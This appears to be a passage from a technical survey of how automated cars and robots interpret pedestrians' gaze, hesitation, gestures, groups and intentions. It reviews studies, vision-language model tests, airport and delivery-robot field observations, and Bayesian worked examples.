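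The difference between using eye gaze and head direction was only a quarter of a centimetre, and the evidence for it weakens after correcting for the number of comparisons. The difference was larger when the shuttle came from behind and to one side, since people could then look at it partly by moving their eyes. Li and colleagues expect eye gaze to help more outdoors, because a headset narrows the view and discourages eye movements. But the headset measured gaze to within about a degree, which a camera on a shuttle can't do. Until cameras come much closer to that accuracy, head direction provides most of the available benefit.

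Gaze direction also helped the forecast more than labels for what the person was looking at. Recording whether the person was looking at a shuttle made the forecast slightly worse. A detector that outputs only "looking" or "not looking" may therefore discard the more useful information, the direction of the gaze.

### A measurable definition of hesitation

People often slow down, pause or stop at the kerb to judge an approaching vehicle, and *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret this as hesitation. A machine needs a definition based on movement. One workable rule is that a person hesitates if, within two metres of the kerb and with a vehicle approaching, they:

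- move towards the road at more than 0.5 m/s;
- then drop below 0.3 m/s for at least half a second;
- then set off towards the road again, at more than 0.5 m/s, within three seconds.

The illustrative figures below show three people's speeds towards the road in metres per second. A negative number means a step back. The first two people start 1.5 metres from the kerb.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
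| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitating | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Slowing to wait | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The person standing still never meets the first condition. The one who slows to wait meets the first two but doesn't set off again. For the first second and a half, this person can't be told apart from the one who is hesitating, and the small step back at two seconds could be a shift of weight. The rule identifies hesitation only at three seconds, when the person is ten centimetres from the kerb and speeding up. That is soon enough for labelling recordings but too late for driving. A moving car has to treat anyone who has just slowed near the kerb as someone who may set off again.

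Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, applied a similar rule to recordings from overhead cameras at four junctions in Washington, D.C. They looked for pedestrians who moved at more than 0.5 m/s, slowed for several frames and sped up again while a left-turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 23 cases, 14 with human drivers and nine with automated vehicles. In several of the nine automated-vehicle cases, the pedestrian began to slow as the vehicle entered the junction without visibly slowing.

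Stepping back is a clearer sign of hesitation than pausing, but it is much rarer. In the shuttle experiment, people set off about 1.6 times per crossing and stepped back only 0.1 to 0.2 times, so a detector that relies on steps back will miss most hesitation.

The rule also doesn't identify why someone paused. In *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual-reality study, people waited longer when containers blocked their view, and older participants waited less than younger ones. Someone who pauses beside a parked van may be unable to see the car.

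Measurement noise also makes pauses hard to detect. If a tracker updates 20 times a second and a person's estimated position jumps by five centimetres between frames, someone standing still appears to move at 1 m/s. Software has to smooth the track to remove such jumps, but heavy smoothing also removes a half-second pause. The car must also subtract its own movement and locate the kerb. In a shared space without kerbs, it can use the edge of its planned path instead.

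### Why a vision-language model misreads gestures

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It can in principle interpret a person's arm, face and surroundings together, which isn't possible from a stick figure alone. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to study what goes wrong in practice.

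The researchers took their clips from JAAD, a 2017 dataset of 346 short videos filmed from cars. Only 23 contained a gesture directed at the vehicle. They added 23 clips in which people only looked at the car and 23 in which people did neither. GPT-4o received still frames from each clip and had to answer 0 for no gesture towards the vehicle, 0.5 for an unclear one or 1 for a clear one. The researchers asked three times in different words and used the majority answer.

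GPT-4o was wrong or undecided on 21 of the 23 clips with gestures, and wrong or, more often, undecided on 26 of the 46 without. The researchers watched these clips, analysed the model's explanations and grouped the causes of error into four categories.

| Category | What caused trouble |
| --- | --- |
| The gesture itself | Small, quick movements near the waist or chest, brief nods, and gestures made while holding a bag |
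| The pedestrian's behaviour | Facing the car, standing near it or crossing its path, which the model took as signs of a gesture that wasn't there |
| The context | Marked crossings, where a gesture seemed unnecessary, and other people in the scene |
| Video quality | Rain, glare, shadows and camera angles that hid small movements |

Of the 21 missed gestures, 16 were subtle and belong to the first category. Most of the invented or suspected gestures came from the second. In 24 clips, the model inferred some interaction from where people stood, faced or walked, and in four it mistook an ordinary arm movement for a signal.

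The categories are more useful as a list of conditions to test than as proven causes. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, and GPT-4o sometimes reported no hand gesture but still answered 0.5. Some of the dataset's labels may be wrong too. The researcher repeatedly watched one clip that was labeled as containing a nod and could not find it. The test dates from January 2025, and newer models may do better.

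### Working out who a signal is for

A car that recognises a wave must also work out whether the wave was meant for it. The direction of the person's face and arm is often enough to tell. Suppose a car is 20 metres up the road and two metres out from the kerb, and the pedestrian's friend is directly across the street. From where the pedestrian stands, the car and the friend are about 84 degrees apart, so even a rough estimate of direction will distinguish them. But a second car ten metres behind the first is only two degrees away from it. No current method of estimating gaze can show which driver the person is looking at from that distance, so the car has to use timing, such as whether the person waved just after it slowed or just after the other car did.

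One person can also address two drivers at once. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) includes gestures in which a person uses one arm movement to tell the nearest driver to stop and another to tell other traffic to go. A single label for the whole person would be wrong for one of the drivers.

Research on identifying whom someone is addressing began with meetings and conversations. *Understanding Multimodal Social Interaction Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) notes that most newer methods for gaze and pointing look for objects or places as targets, rather than people. In *GRASP*, Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could tell who looks or gestures at whom in videos of television dialogue, conversations and party games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified the type of gesture in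 85% of questions, but the target of someone's gaze in only 43%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 69% and 39%, respectively.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, rewarding it when its reasoning correctly named the people involved. Its overall score rose from 43.0% to 52.6%, slightly above Gemini's 50.5%, but it still identified only 37% of gaze targets. Other AI systems produced most of the dataset's labels, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The videos also contain no traffic. Even so, developers should test recognising a gesture and finding its target separately, because the gap between the two is wide.

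### Missing data and acted gestures

For years, researchers trained and tested detectors mainly on JAAD and its successor PIE, which has six hours of video from Toronto. Both datasets contain many frames but relatively few people. Belkada and colleagues count 686 pedestrians in JAAD and 1,842 in PIE. They built a successor called LOOK, which has about 7,900 people from four cities on three continents but labels only whether someone is looking at the camera. Another successor, STIP, has over a million frames from the United States, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), and is meant for predicting whether people will cross.

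Natural gestures are hard to collect because pedestrians seldom make them. If 6% of pedestrians gesture, as in the observations from Leeds, Athens and Munich, collecting 1,000 gestures takes nearly 17,000 encounters. At the 2.7% that Bossen and colleagues cite, it takes about 37,000. Most of those gestures would be in daylight, and few would come from children or wheelchair users.

It is much easier to film someone acting out gestures. To test three vision-language models that can run offline, Bossen and colleagues filmed one person making eight gestures in front of a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, which combines the share of gestures found with the share of detections that are right. Human experts scored 0.70, so even people with a clear view often missed the intended message without a street scene for context.

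Actors know their gestures will be judged, so they tend to make them large and complete, with both hands free. Most of the gestures that GPT-4o missed in JAAD were small and quick, and some came from people carrying shopping. Actors also get no reply to their gestures, while a real pedestrian who sees the car keep coming may repeat the wave or make it bigger, as the shuttle attendant in Sion did. This escalation is evidence of what the first wave meant.

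In *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026), GPT-4o was given still photographs of six distinct hand gestures and named 98.4% of them correctly. The tasks differ, but the contrast with two clear successes in 23 street clips suggests that a high score on posed gestures predicts little about how well a model reads gestures on the street.

### Testing detection

Gestures should be about as common in a test set as they are on the street. Suppose a detector finds 90% of gestures and falsely reports one for 5% of people who make none. In a set like the one used for *Gesture Matters*, where 129 of 180 clips contain a gesture, about 98% of its detections will be correct. Among 1,000 pedestrians of whom 60 gesture, the same detector finds 54 real gestures and reports 47 false ones, so nearly half its detections are wrong.

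Testers should count encounters rather than video frames, because the 30 frames of a one-second wave are not 30 separate successes. They should also record how long the car took to detect the signal, and count "unsure" separately from "wrong".

Developers then need to break down error rates by gesture, distance, light and type of person. Four gestures, three distances, three kinds of light and four types of person make 144 combinations. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, showing that the error rate in one combination is below 1% takes about 300 error-free trials, or 43,200 for all of them. Developers can't realistically film that many natural gestures, so they have to start with the combinations where a mistake would do most harm.

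| Signal | If the car misses it | If the car invents it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Stop, let me cross" | It may keep going as the person steps out | It brakes for no reason, and a driver behind may hit it |
| "Go on" | Both wait | It may keep going as the person steps out |
| "Thank you" | Little happens if it keeps yielding | It may wait for someone who isn't crossing |
| Glance towards the car | It slows more than it needs to | It may assume that the person has seen it |
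| Hesitation | It may assume that the person will stay put | It waits for someone who isn't crossing |

Falsely detecting a "go on" gesture is worse than missing one, while the reverse is usually true for "stop". The car should therefore set a higher detection threshold for signals that would let it keep going than for signals that would make it slow down.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a system tends to miss needed actions or call for unnecessary ones. In the *SafeGesture* test, models had to choose a safe response to each gesture in settings such as a traffic lane, a crossing or a factory. GPT-4o chose correctly in 53.3% of cases. Ignoring the picture and always giving the most common right answer for the setting would have scored 58.3%. In 20.4% of cases GPT-4o recognised the gesture but failed to call for action when action was needed, and in 2.9% it called for action unnecessarily.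 Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model, made the first error in 1.9% of cases and the second in 33.1%. A car making the first error would drive on when someone needed it to stop, while a car making the second would keep stopping for people who hadn't asked for anything.

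## Recognising groups, queues and what a place is for

The meaning of a movement or a pause depends on the place and on the other people in it, so a machine could detect either one perfectly and still misjudge it. A half step forward at a kerb suggests that someone is about to cross the road, but in a café queue it usually means only that the person in front has moved up. Someone who stands still for five minutes outside a public toilet is probably waiting for a companion, but someone who does so in the middle of a corridor may be lost or unwell.

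An agent has to work out where a person is going, who they are with and what they are doing there. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) organises its study of airport cleaning robots around roughly these questions. The answers affect one another. A child at the kerb will probably cross when the rest of the family does, and someone queueing at an ice-cream van may not plan to cross, even if they are standing close to the road.

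### Two cleaning robots in an airport

Brown and colleagues filmed two commercial robots, the chest-high Nilfisk Liberty SC60 and the hip-high Ecobot 40, cleaning the floors of a large European airport during normal daytime hours. From six hours of video, the researchers chose forty fragments, each ten seconds to three minutes long. Some showed trouble, some went unusually smoothly and others were typical. They then transcribed 22 shorter clips move by move, as described earlier for street encounters. An airport suits this method because most passengers are meeting the robot for the first time and have only their ordinary expectations to guide them.

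In one episode, the Ecobot sweeps around a closed gate without bothering anyone. When a plane arrives and passengers stream out, the robot drives into the gate area and gets stuck behind a luggage trolley. People have to walk round it until a cleaning supervisor drives it away. The same floor has become a passage for arriving passengers. A machine has to recognise what a place is being used for, and preferably what it is about to be used for. Detecting each passenger helps little, because the robot is already in the wrong place by the time they appear. The airport's arrivals data could give it several minutes' warning, so this is probably the easiest of the failures to prevent.

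In a hall, a robot has to work out where people are going. A couple and a mother with a child are walking near each other but not together. The robot could have carried on and been out of their way, but it stops right in front of them, and they stop too. After a few seconds, one pair passes on the left and the other on the right. The robot then sets off into the new path of the mother and child, and she has to pull the child along almost at a run. This is the halting problem, in which others can't tell whether a stopped machine is yielding, stuck or about to move. The robot needed to recognise that the people had changed course because it stopped, and to update its forecast. It also needed to recognise two pairs, because it would miss the split if it treated the four people as one group, and could go between the mother and her child if it treated them as four individuals.

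At a café, three people are queueing when the robot heads for the gap between the first and the second. The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him step back to let it through. The robot stops and wiggles. The second person moves again to widen the gap. The robot's steering wheel spins all the way right, then all the way left. It finally goes round the queue, so the third person has to move as well.

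A planner that represents three people queuing at a counter as separate obstacles will find a usable gap between them. A person would see a line whose order matters and a gap that leads only to the counter. The machine has to recognise that strangers can form a group through what they are doing, and that the space between them is in use.

The last episode takes place outside the toilets, where eight people are waiting or going in. The robot moves back and forth about a metre from the doors. A couple has just reunited when it heads between them and the bags they have left on the floor, and they have to grab the bags. The robot finally stops in front of the toilet door. A suitcase is easy to detect as an obstacle, but the robot also has to recognise whose it is and that separating people from their luggage is a nuisance, especially in an airport. It must also infer that people standing near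 a toilet door have a reason to be there and will probably stay.

Brown and colleagues call this ability "scenic intelligibility", a term they take from Lena Jayyusi. A place and what people do there each help an observer understand the other. Someone in an unfamiliar town can recognise a tea shop from its counter and the people drinking tea. The researchers suggest that robots are at a disadvantage because they never need the toilet or have heavy bags to look after. That may matter less than they think, since a model trained on enough pictures and descriptions of airports could learn why people wait outside toilets without that experience.

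### Whether avoiding collisions is good enough

The robots mostly avoided collisions, and Brown and colleagues fairly present the case that this was good enough. The delays were brief, and people walked round the robots. People in public spaces deal with small disruptions all the time. The robots saved the cleaning staff time and helped the airport look modern, and the people involved considered them a success.

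The researchers still argue that this is not good enough. Small frustrations add up across many passengers, and an emergency stop that prevents a crash can turn the robot into a new obstacle. Part of the cleaners' job had also become supervising the robots, positioning them and taking over when one got too close to people. The researchers expect today's inconvenience to become disruption as more robots are introduced.

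The study can't show how large these burdens are. It covers two robots in one airport, the researchers picked revealing clips, and their visible cameras may have attracted some of the stares. If a robot delays 200 passengers an hour by three seconds each, they lose ten minutes in total, which may well be less than the cleaning time the robot saves. The trade-off is worse if a supervisor has to stay nearby or if the robot delays someone who can't easily step aside.

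Cleaners can also avoid much of the trouble by running the robots at night, when the gates are quieter, but a robot delivering lunch has to work in the middle of the day.

### Delivery robots on pavements

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) followed knee-high Starship Technologies delivery robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. People seldom gave the robots much open attention, but they kept making small adjustments for them, by stepping around them, waiting for them or helping them. The researchers call this effort accommodation work.

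When people make room for a robot, "accommodation does not imply acceptance", as Pelikan and colleagues put it. A window cleaner, for example, stopped working to let a robot through, but it slowed down instead of hurrying past as a person would. He said "hurry up" and gave it a little kick. He had lost patience after doing the robot a favour, though the kick might look like abuse. Elsewhere, a restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. One passer-by pressed the button at a crossing for a robot. Another pedestrian nearly tripped when the robot in front braked so hard that its back wheels left the ground.

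Objects are part of the setting too. Wheelie bins on the pavement repeatedly held up a robot, each time for between 30 seconds and over a minute. Residents who see a row of bins know it is collection day and the bins will soon be gone, whereas scaffolding may stay for months.

*Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025), by the same team, looks more closely at who gives way. By custom, a person walking alone goes round people who are walking together. But when a robot met three people on a wide pavement, it drove straight at them and braked, so they had to walk round it. On a narrower pavement, a pair dropped into single file and squeezed past a post along the kerb. Someone pushing a buggy, who would normally go first where space is tight, had to pull in against the shop fronts and stop completely, and blew out their cheeks in exasperation. The robot's braking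 shows that it could detect obstacles, but nothing in its movement suggests that it recognised a group or a buggy.

Bystanders can also misread whom a robot is responding to. At the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked for one pedestrian, and a second pedestrian took this as an offer to go first. The robot then started moving towards the second pedestrian, who had to hurry out of the way.

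For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025), Cheon and Shin spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul, walking alongside delivery robots throughout their working day. The robots had been there for more than a year, so much of the novelty had worn off. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely gave way to them. When people blocked its path, a robot used a car horn or a polite recorded voice to ask them to move. It never did this for banners, boxes, dogs or other robots. The robots could evidently tell people from objects, but they used the distinction mainly to get people out of their way.

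The setting also changed how people behaved. The central site has about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, many walking fast and using their phones. Most didn't look down, so they often avoided the robot only at the last moment. At the quieter site, people stopped to watch it. Office workers heading out for lunch tended to find the robot a nuisance, while those coming back sometimes patted it. A machine that learns how people respond to it should therefore account for the time of day as well as the place.

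Cheon and Shin describe their findings as partial and give no counts. Still, their work supports the British studies because a separate team found the same imbalance with different robots in a much busier city.

Accommodation also requires space. In August 2026, several Coco delivery robots blocked a Chicago pavement after they all rerouted at once while leaving their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that about 100 delivery robots from two companies operate in the city. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Chicago has added a complaint category for the robots, which should capture blocked pavements. But people are unlikely to report that they stepped aside, so the city will learn little about everyday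 accommodation work from complaints.

### People whose movements a model may misread

The cues in the previous sections mostly depend on a person being able to walk and see. A wheelchair user doesn't take a half step and usually can't move sideways without turning first, so a forecast based on walkers may wrongly predict a sidestep.

On 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (Disability Scoop, 2025) reports that the robot stopped suddenly as Chaney accelerated to get round it, and the two collided. The company said that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead made the robot get in his way. It called the full stop the robot's "fail-safe state".

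We can't tell from this explanation whether the system misread the scooter in particular or would have blocked a walker too. But a walker could probably have stepped round the stopped robot. Stopping is safe only if the other person has room and time to respond, which depends on how they move. In its account of its safety standards, Serve Robotics lists wheelchairs, pushchairs and groups among the things its robots must be designed for, but the collision shows that listing them is not enough. Chaney asked the company to set up an accessibility council, which could help it find such failures before the public does.

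If a blind pedestrian's face happens to point towards a vehicle, the vehicle may wrongly classify them as having noticed it and keep going. It should disregard head direction when the person has a white cane or a guide dog. A robot that gives way by stopping silently may not help a blind person either, because they can't see that it has stopped and may find it only when their cane hits it.

Luggage and parked cars can easily hide small children, who can also change direction abruptly. People can tell that a parent and child belong together even when they are some distance apart, but software that groups people by distance may treat them as separate. Children may also be interested in the robot itself. Pelikan and colleagues filmed young children blocking a robot while inspecting it, so a child standing in front of one may not be trying to go anywhere.

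The street studies probably miss some of these problems. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that neither fieldworker had a physical, visual or hearing impairment, and that this limited what they could understand about other people's encounters.

### Computing who belongs together

Software can already find many groups. *Where Should I Join?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a picture with depth measurements and an instruction such as "Join the queue at the coffee stall". The system identifies the people in the queue and works out where a robot should stand and which way it should face.

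Checking every possible group would take too long. Among *N* people, there are 2^*N* − 1 − *N* possible groups of two or more, which makes 247 for the eight people outside the airport toilets and over a million for twenty. The system therefore places everyone on a floor plan and calculates how strongly each pair is linked. A standard formula for this is:

link strength = exp(−*d*² ÷ (*s*₁ × *s*₂))

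Here *d* is the distance between the two people, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are each person's distance to a nearby neighbour. Two people one metre apart in a queue with one-metre spacing have a link strength of exp(−1), or 0.37. If the whole queue spreads out to two-metre spacing, their link strength stays the same. A passer-by three metres from the queue, whose nearest neighbours are also three metres away, has a link strength of 0.05 with the person at the end.

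The system splits the crowd where links are weak, then splits the pieces again. It tries several cut-offs each time and keeps every piece as a candidate group. A trained image-and-text model then picks the candidate that best fits the instruction.

The researchers compared their system with general AI models on conversations, queues and audiences. The first score below is F1, also used in the gesture tests and applied here to the members of each group. The general models in the table were given worked examples.

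| System | Finding the group (F1) | Time | Valid place and direction to stand | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.9 s | 90% | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 5.5 s | 60% | 49 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 4.2 s | 54% | 28 s |

The general models were about as good at finding the group, but much worse at working out how the robot should move in response. A cleaning robot also needs to know where the next person would join, but so that it can keep clear of that spot. The system learned where to stand from simulated groups of people who follow one another, face one another or face the same thing, but people waiting outside a toilet may do none of these.

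Distance alone can't identify a queue, so software also needs to know which way people are facing. One workable rule is that three or more people form a queue if, for at least ten seconds:

- each stands within 1.5 metres of the next;
- each body points within 45 degrees of the person in front, or of the counter;
- the first person is within two metres of the counter.

The planner can then treat the lines between neighbours, and the metre behind the last person, as occupied. A robot 80 centimetres wide would fit through a 1.2-metre gap in the café queue with 20 centimetres to spare on each side, but this rule stops it from going through. The rule will miss queues in which people turn to chat, or stand anywhere and remember who came last, so designers need to find out how people queue in each place.

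Accurate grouping may matter less in a dense crowd. Wang and Steinfeld (2026), in *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation*, found that grouping accuracy only marginally affected a robot's navigation in dense crowds, so their system uses just the visible edges of groups. The effect is probably small because a packed crowd leaves few gaps to cut through. The robot's choice of gap did matter at the café queue, which had only three people and plenty of space around it.

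### Describing a scene with a vision-language model

Geometric rules can be used to find a line of people, but not to tell why they are there. A vision-language model can also use cues such as the counter, the toilet sign and the luggage. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with an ordinary planner. The planner finds collision-free paths and draws three to six of them on the camera image, and the model selects the one that should disturb people least. A separate controller handles speed and avoids moving pedestrians, so the robot can react without waiting for the model.

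GPT-4o chose paths well but too slowly, so the researchers trained a smaller model on 4,851 examples of its choices. In four kinds of social situation, a four-legged robot spent less time in people's personal space with the smaller model than with the other methods tested. With the smaller model, it never entered a "social zone", an area people are using for an activity. However, the model learned etiquette from GPT-4o rather than from the people who use a particular place, so it may miss local differences.

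Processing speed remains a problem for some systems. *SOPD-SocialNav* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that chose to pass beside a conversation and a two-person queue rather than drive straight at them. It processed about one image a second. At a walking pace, a robot would travel about 1.4 metres between images, and someone could step out of the queue in that time.

*SocialNav-SUB* (2025) tested vision-language models on questions about where people were, how they were moving and how they were interacting. The best model agreed with human answers less well than a simpler rule-based approach did. Newer models may now outperform the rules, but developers should keep such rules as a baseline.

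### Testing whether an agent understands the setting

A good test would use pairs of clips that show people in the same arrangement but in different settings. Three people in a line at a counter are queueing, while three people in a line crossing a hall may just be walking the same way. If an agent gives the same answer for both, it is ignoring the setting. Testers can also hide the counter or the toilet door and check whether the answer changes. They should score separately whether the agent finds the group, understands its activity and chooses a suitable path, because the results for joining a group show how much these abilities can differ.

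Field tests should measure accommodation work directly. Observers can count how many of every 100 people nearby stop, change course or move their belongings, and how often staff have to step in. They also need the same counts from the same place when a person is pushing a machine of similar size. Any large floor cleaner gets in the way to some extent, so this comparison is needed to tell how much of the trouble comes from the robot's poor understanding. Observers should cover both quiet and busy periods, including the minutes before and after a plane arrives.

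Ordinary footage will contain too few of the people the agent is most likely to misread. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 300 encounters without a failure, so if one passer-by in a hundred uses a wheelchair, the agent would have to observe about 30,000 people to test how it treats wheelchair users. Paying wheelchair users to take part in trials would be quicker. They could also help decide what counts as a failure, since a robot can keep its distance and still block the only dropped kerb.

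## Estimating what a person intends

The car has now observed that the person at the kerb glanced at it, took half a step, stopped and waved, and that nobody is with them. To plan its next move, the car needs to use these cues to estimate the probability of a definite event. In this section, that event is "crossing now", meaning that the person steps off the kerb within the next three seconds.

### From cues to a probability

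The standard method is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, which is the probability before the person's behaviour is taken into account. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each cue multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of people about to cross who show the cue ÷ share of other people who show it

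The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that when a car approaches, 30 of every 100 people standing at this spot cross now. The odds of crossing now are then 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability of crossing now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Glance | 2 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Half step | 6 | 5.14 | 0.84 |
| Wave meaning "go on" | 1/6 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

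This calculation wrongly treats the cues as independent. People who are about to step out usually look first, so the half step partly repeats the evidence from the glance. Suppose the half step multiplies the odds by only three once the glance is taken into account. The probability is then 0.72 after the half step and 0.30 after the wave. Counting the same evidence twice raised the final figure from 0.30 to 0.46.

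*GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) gives measured frequencies from PIE, the Toronto video dataset. Four seconds before the moment of crossing, 73% of people who went on to cross had their head turned to the road, against 37% of those who didn't. A turned head roughly doubles the odds of crossing. Standing still roughly halves them (34% of those who crossed against 64% of those who didn't). Moving towards the road makes little difference that early (38% against 30%), and the gap widens only in the last two seconds. A factor of six for a half step could therefore be reasonable just before someone crosses, but not four seconds ahead.

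Their experiments also show that a cue can be useful alone but add little to other cues. They trained a vision-language model to predict crossings, with a prompt listing up to seven cues to check. For crossings four seconds ahead, its F1 score was 0.31 with no cues listed, 0.50 with only the head-and-gaze cue, and 0.55 with all seven. The score was also 0.55 with every cue except head and gaze. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be noise.

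The direct remedy is to count outcomes for combinations of cues, such as how often people who glance and then take a half step go on to cross. This soon requires more data than developers have, because ten yes-or-no cues make 1,024 combinations. Developers can count outcomes for the common combinations and train a model to estimate the rest.

The prior should also come from counts at the same place, for which surveys are a poor substitute. Motamedi and colleagues asked 212 people, mostly in the United States, how willing they would be to cross in front of a fully driverless vehicle. Their attitude to such vehicles predicted their answers far better than other pedestrians' behaviour did (standardised coefficients of 0.65 and 0.12). But a car can't observe a person's attitude, and general willingness to cross doesn't measure the chance that someone will step out in the next three seconds.

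### The same wave on two streets

The likelihood ratio for a gesture depends on the place as well as the gesture. Suppose that on one street people mostly wave to let cars go first. Six in 100 of those who stay at the kerb wave, compared with one in 100 of those about to cross, so the ratio is 1/6, as in the table. On another street, people raise a hand to ask for the right of way or to say thanks. Six in 100 of those about to cross wave, compared with two in 100 of the others, so the ratio is 3. If the probability that a person will cross starts at 0.72, a wave lowers it to 0.30 on the first street and raises it to 0.89 on the second.

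The absence of a wave is very weak evidence of what a person intends. On the first street, 99% of people about to cross and 94% of the others don't wave, so seeing no wave raises the probability that a person is about to cross only from 0.72 to 0.73.

All this assumes that the wave was meant for the car. If the person was greeting a friend, the wave may carry no information about crossing, and the estimate should stay at 0.72. The car can keep the addressee as a separate hypothesis and average over it:

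P(crossing) = P(for the car) × P(crossing if for the car) + P(for the friend) × P(crossing if for the friend)

If the car assigns a 70% chance that the wave was meant for it, its estimate on the first street is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.43. If it then sees that the person's face and arm point at the friend, and lowers the 70% to 10%, the estimate rises to 0.68. Software that had recorded only "go on" could not make this correction.

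### Predicting the path alone

Many systems forecast movement directly, without estimating intent. The simplest assume the person will keep the same speed and direction. Learned versions use patterns in how the person's position in the image and the car's speed have changed. Vinkestijn and You compared their own system with others, including a learned one called TrEP, and gave every system about half a second of video.

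The figures below are AUC, the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen person who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers trained all three systems on Toronto footage, then also tested them on JAAD, which was filmed in other places.

| System | Toronto, 4 s ahead | Toronto, 2 s ahead | JAAD, 4 s ahead | JAAD, 2 s ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
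| Path model (TrEP) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Vision-language model | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The path model did better than the vision-language model in the city it was trained on, but elsewhere its predictions four seconds ahead were no better than guessing. That fits the cue frequencies, since there is little movement to go on so early. However, the JAAD test had only 59 samples at four seconds, and 0.63 isn't a good score.

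Four seconds matters because a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h, according to Vinkestijn and You. An automated car may react faster, but it still needs time to brake.

### Inferring a goal

A second approach works out where the person is trying to go. It assumes that people act roughly rationally, which for walking means only that they tend not to take detours. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a standard formula that comes down to this:

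P(step, given a goal) ∝ exp(−β × detour)

The detour is the distance a step adds to the shortest route to the goal. The sign ∝ means the values for all possible steps are scaled to add up to one. β sets how strictly people are assumed to avoid detours.

Suppose a person is heading either for a shop eight metres away, straight across the road, or for a bus stop 20 metres along the pavement. They can take a half-metre step towards the road, away from it, or either way along the pavement. They step towards the road, which adds nothing to the walk to the shop but about half a metre to the walk to the bus stop. With β at 3.5 per metre, the step has a probability of 0.74 if they want the shop and 0.12 if they want the bus stop, so it multiplies the odds that they want the shop by about six. With β at 1, it multiplies those odds by only 1.7, and with β at zero, it provides no evidence of where they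 are heading.

This method is attractive because it needs a map of likely destinations rather than thousands of recorded crossings. However, it is weak in the situations that make the kerb scene difficult. Standing still is not a detour, so someone waiting at the kerb gives the formula no information. The formula also doesn't account for glances or waves unless designers add them.

### Asking a vision-language model

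A vision-language model can process a glance, a wave and a bus stop together. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) tested four such models on dashboard video. Each model received 16 frames with the pedestrian marked by a red box and predicted whether that person would be crossing 16 frames (about half a second) later.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On the clips used to tune the prompts, GPT-4V was right 54% of the time with a basic question and 62% when the prompt mentioned posture, limbs and body orientation. Adding the car's speed as a number gave 64%, and a sentence about how the speed had changed gave 72%.

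On the test clips, GPT-4V reached 81% on PIE, 74% on JAAD and 74% on FU-PIP, a small set of busy junction scenes. All seven specialised networks the team lists for PIE did at least as well as GPT-4V, and the best, PIP-Net, reached 91%. On FU-PIP, GPT-4V beat PIP-Net by one percentage point, which is about one clip out of 94. The team's own results therefore don't support its conclusion that the larger general models consistently outperform specialised networks.

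*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) goes further by connecting a model's answer to the brakes of a simulated car. When the car comes within 15 metres of a pedestrian at a junction, the system takes one camera image and the record of the car's and pedestrian's movements so far. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, describes the image, including where the person is facing and whether they look like a child, an adult or a senior. A second model, GPT-OSS 20B, receives this description, the movement record and six worked examples from Toronto. It classifies the person as yielding or not and gives reasons. If the answer is "not yielding", the car brakes, braking earlier for children and seniors.

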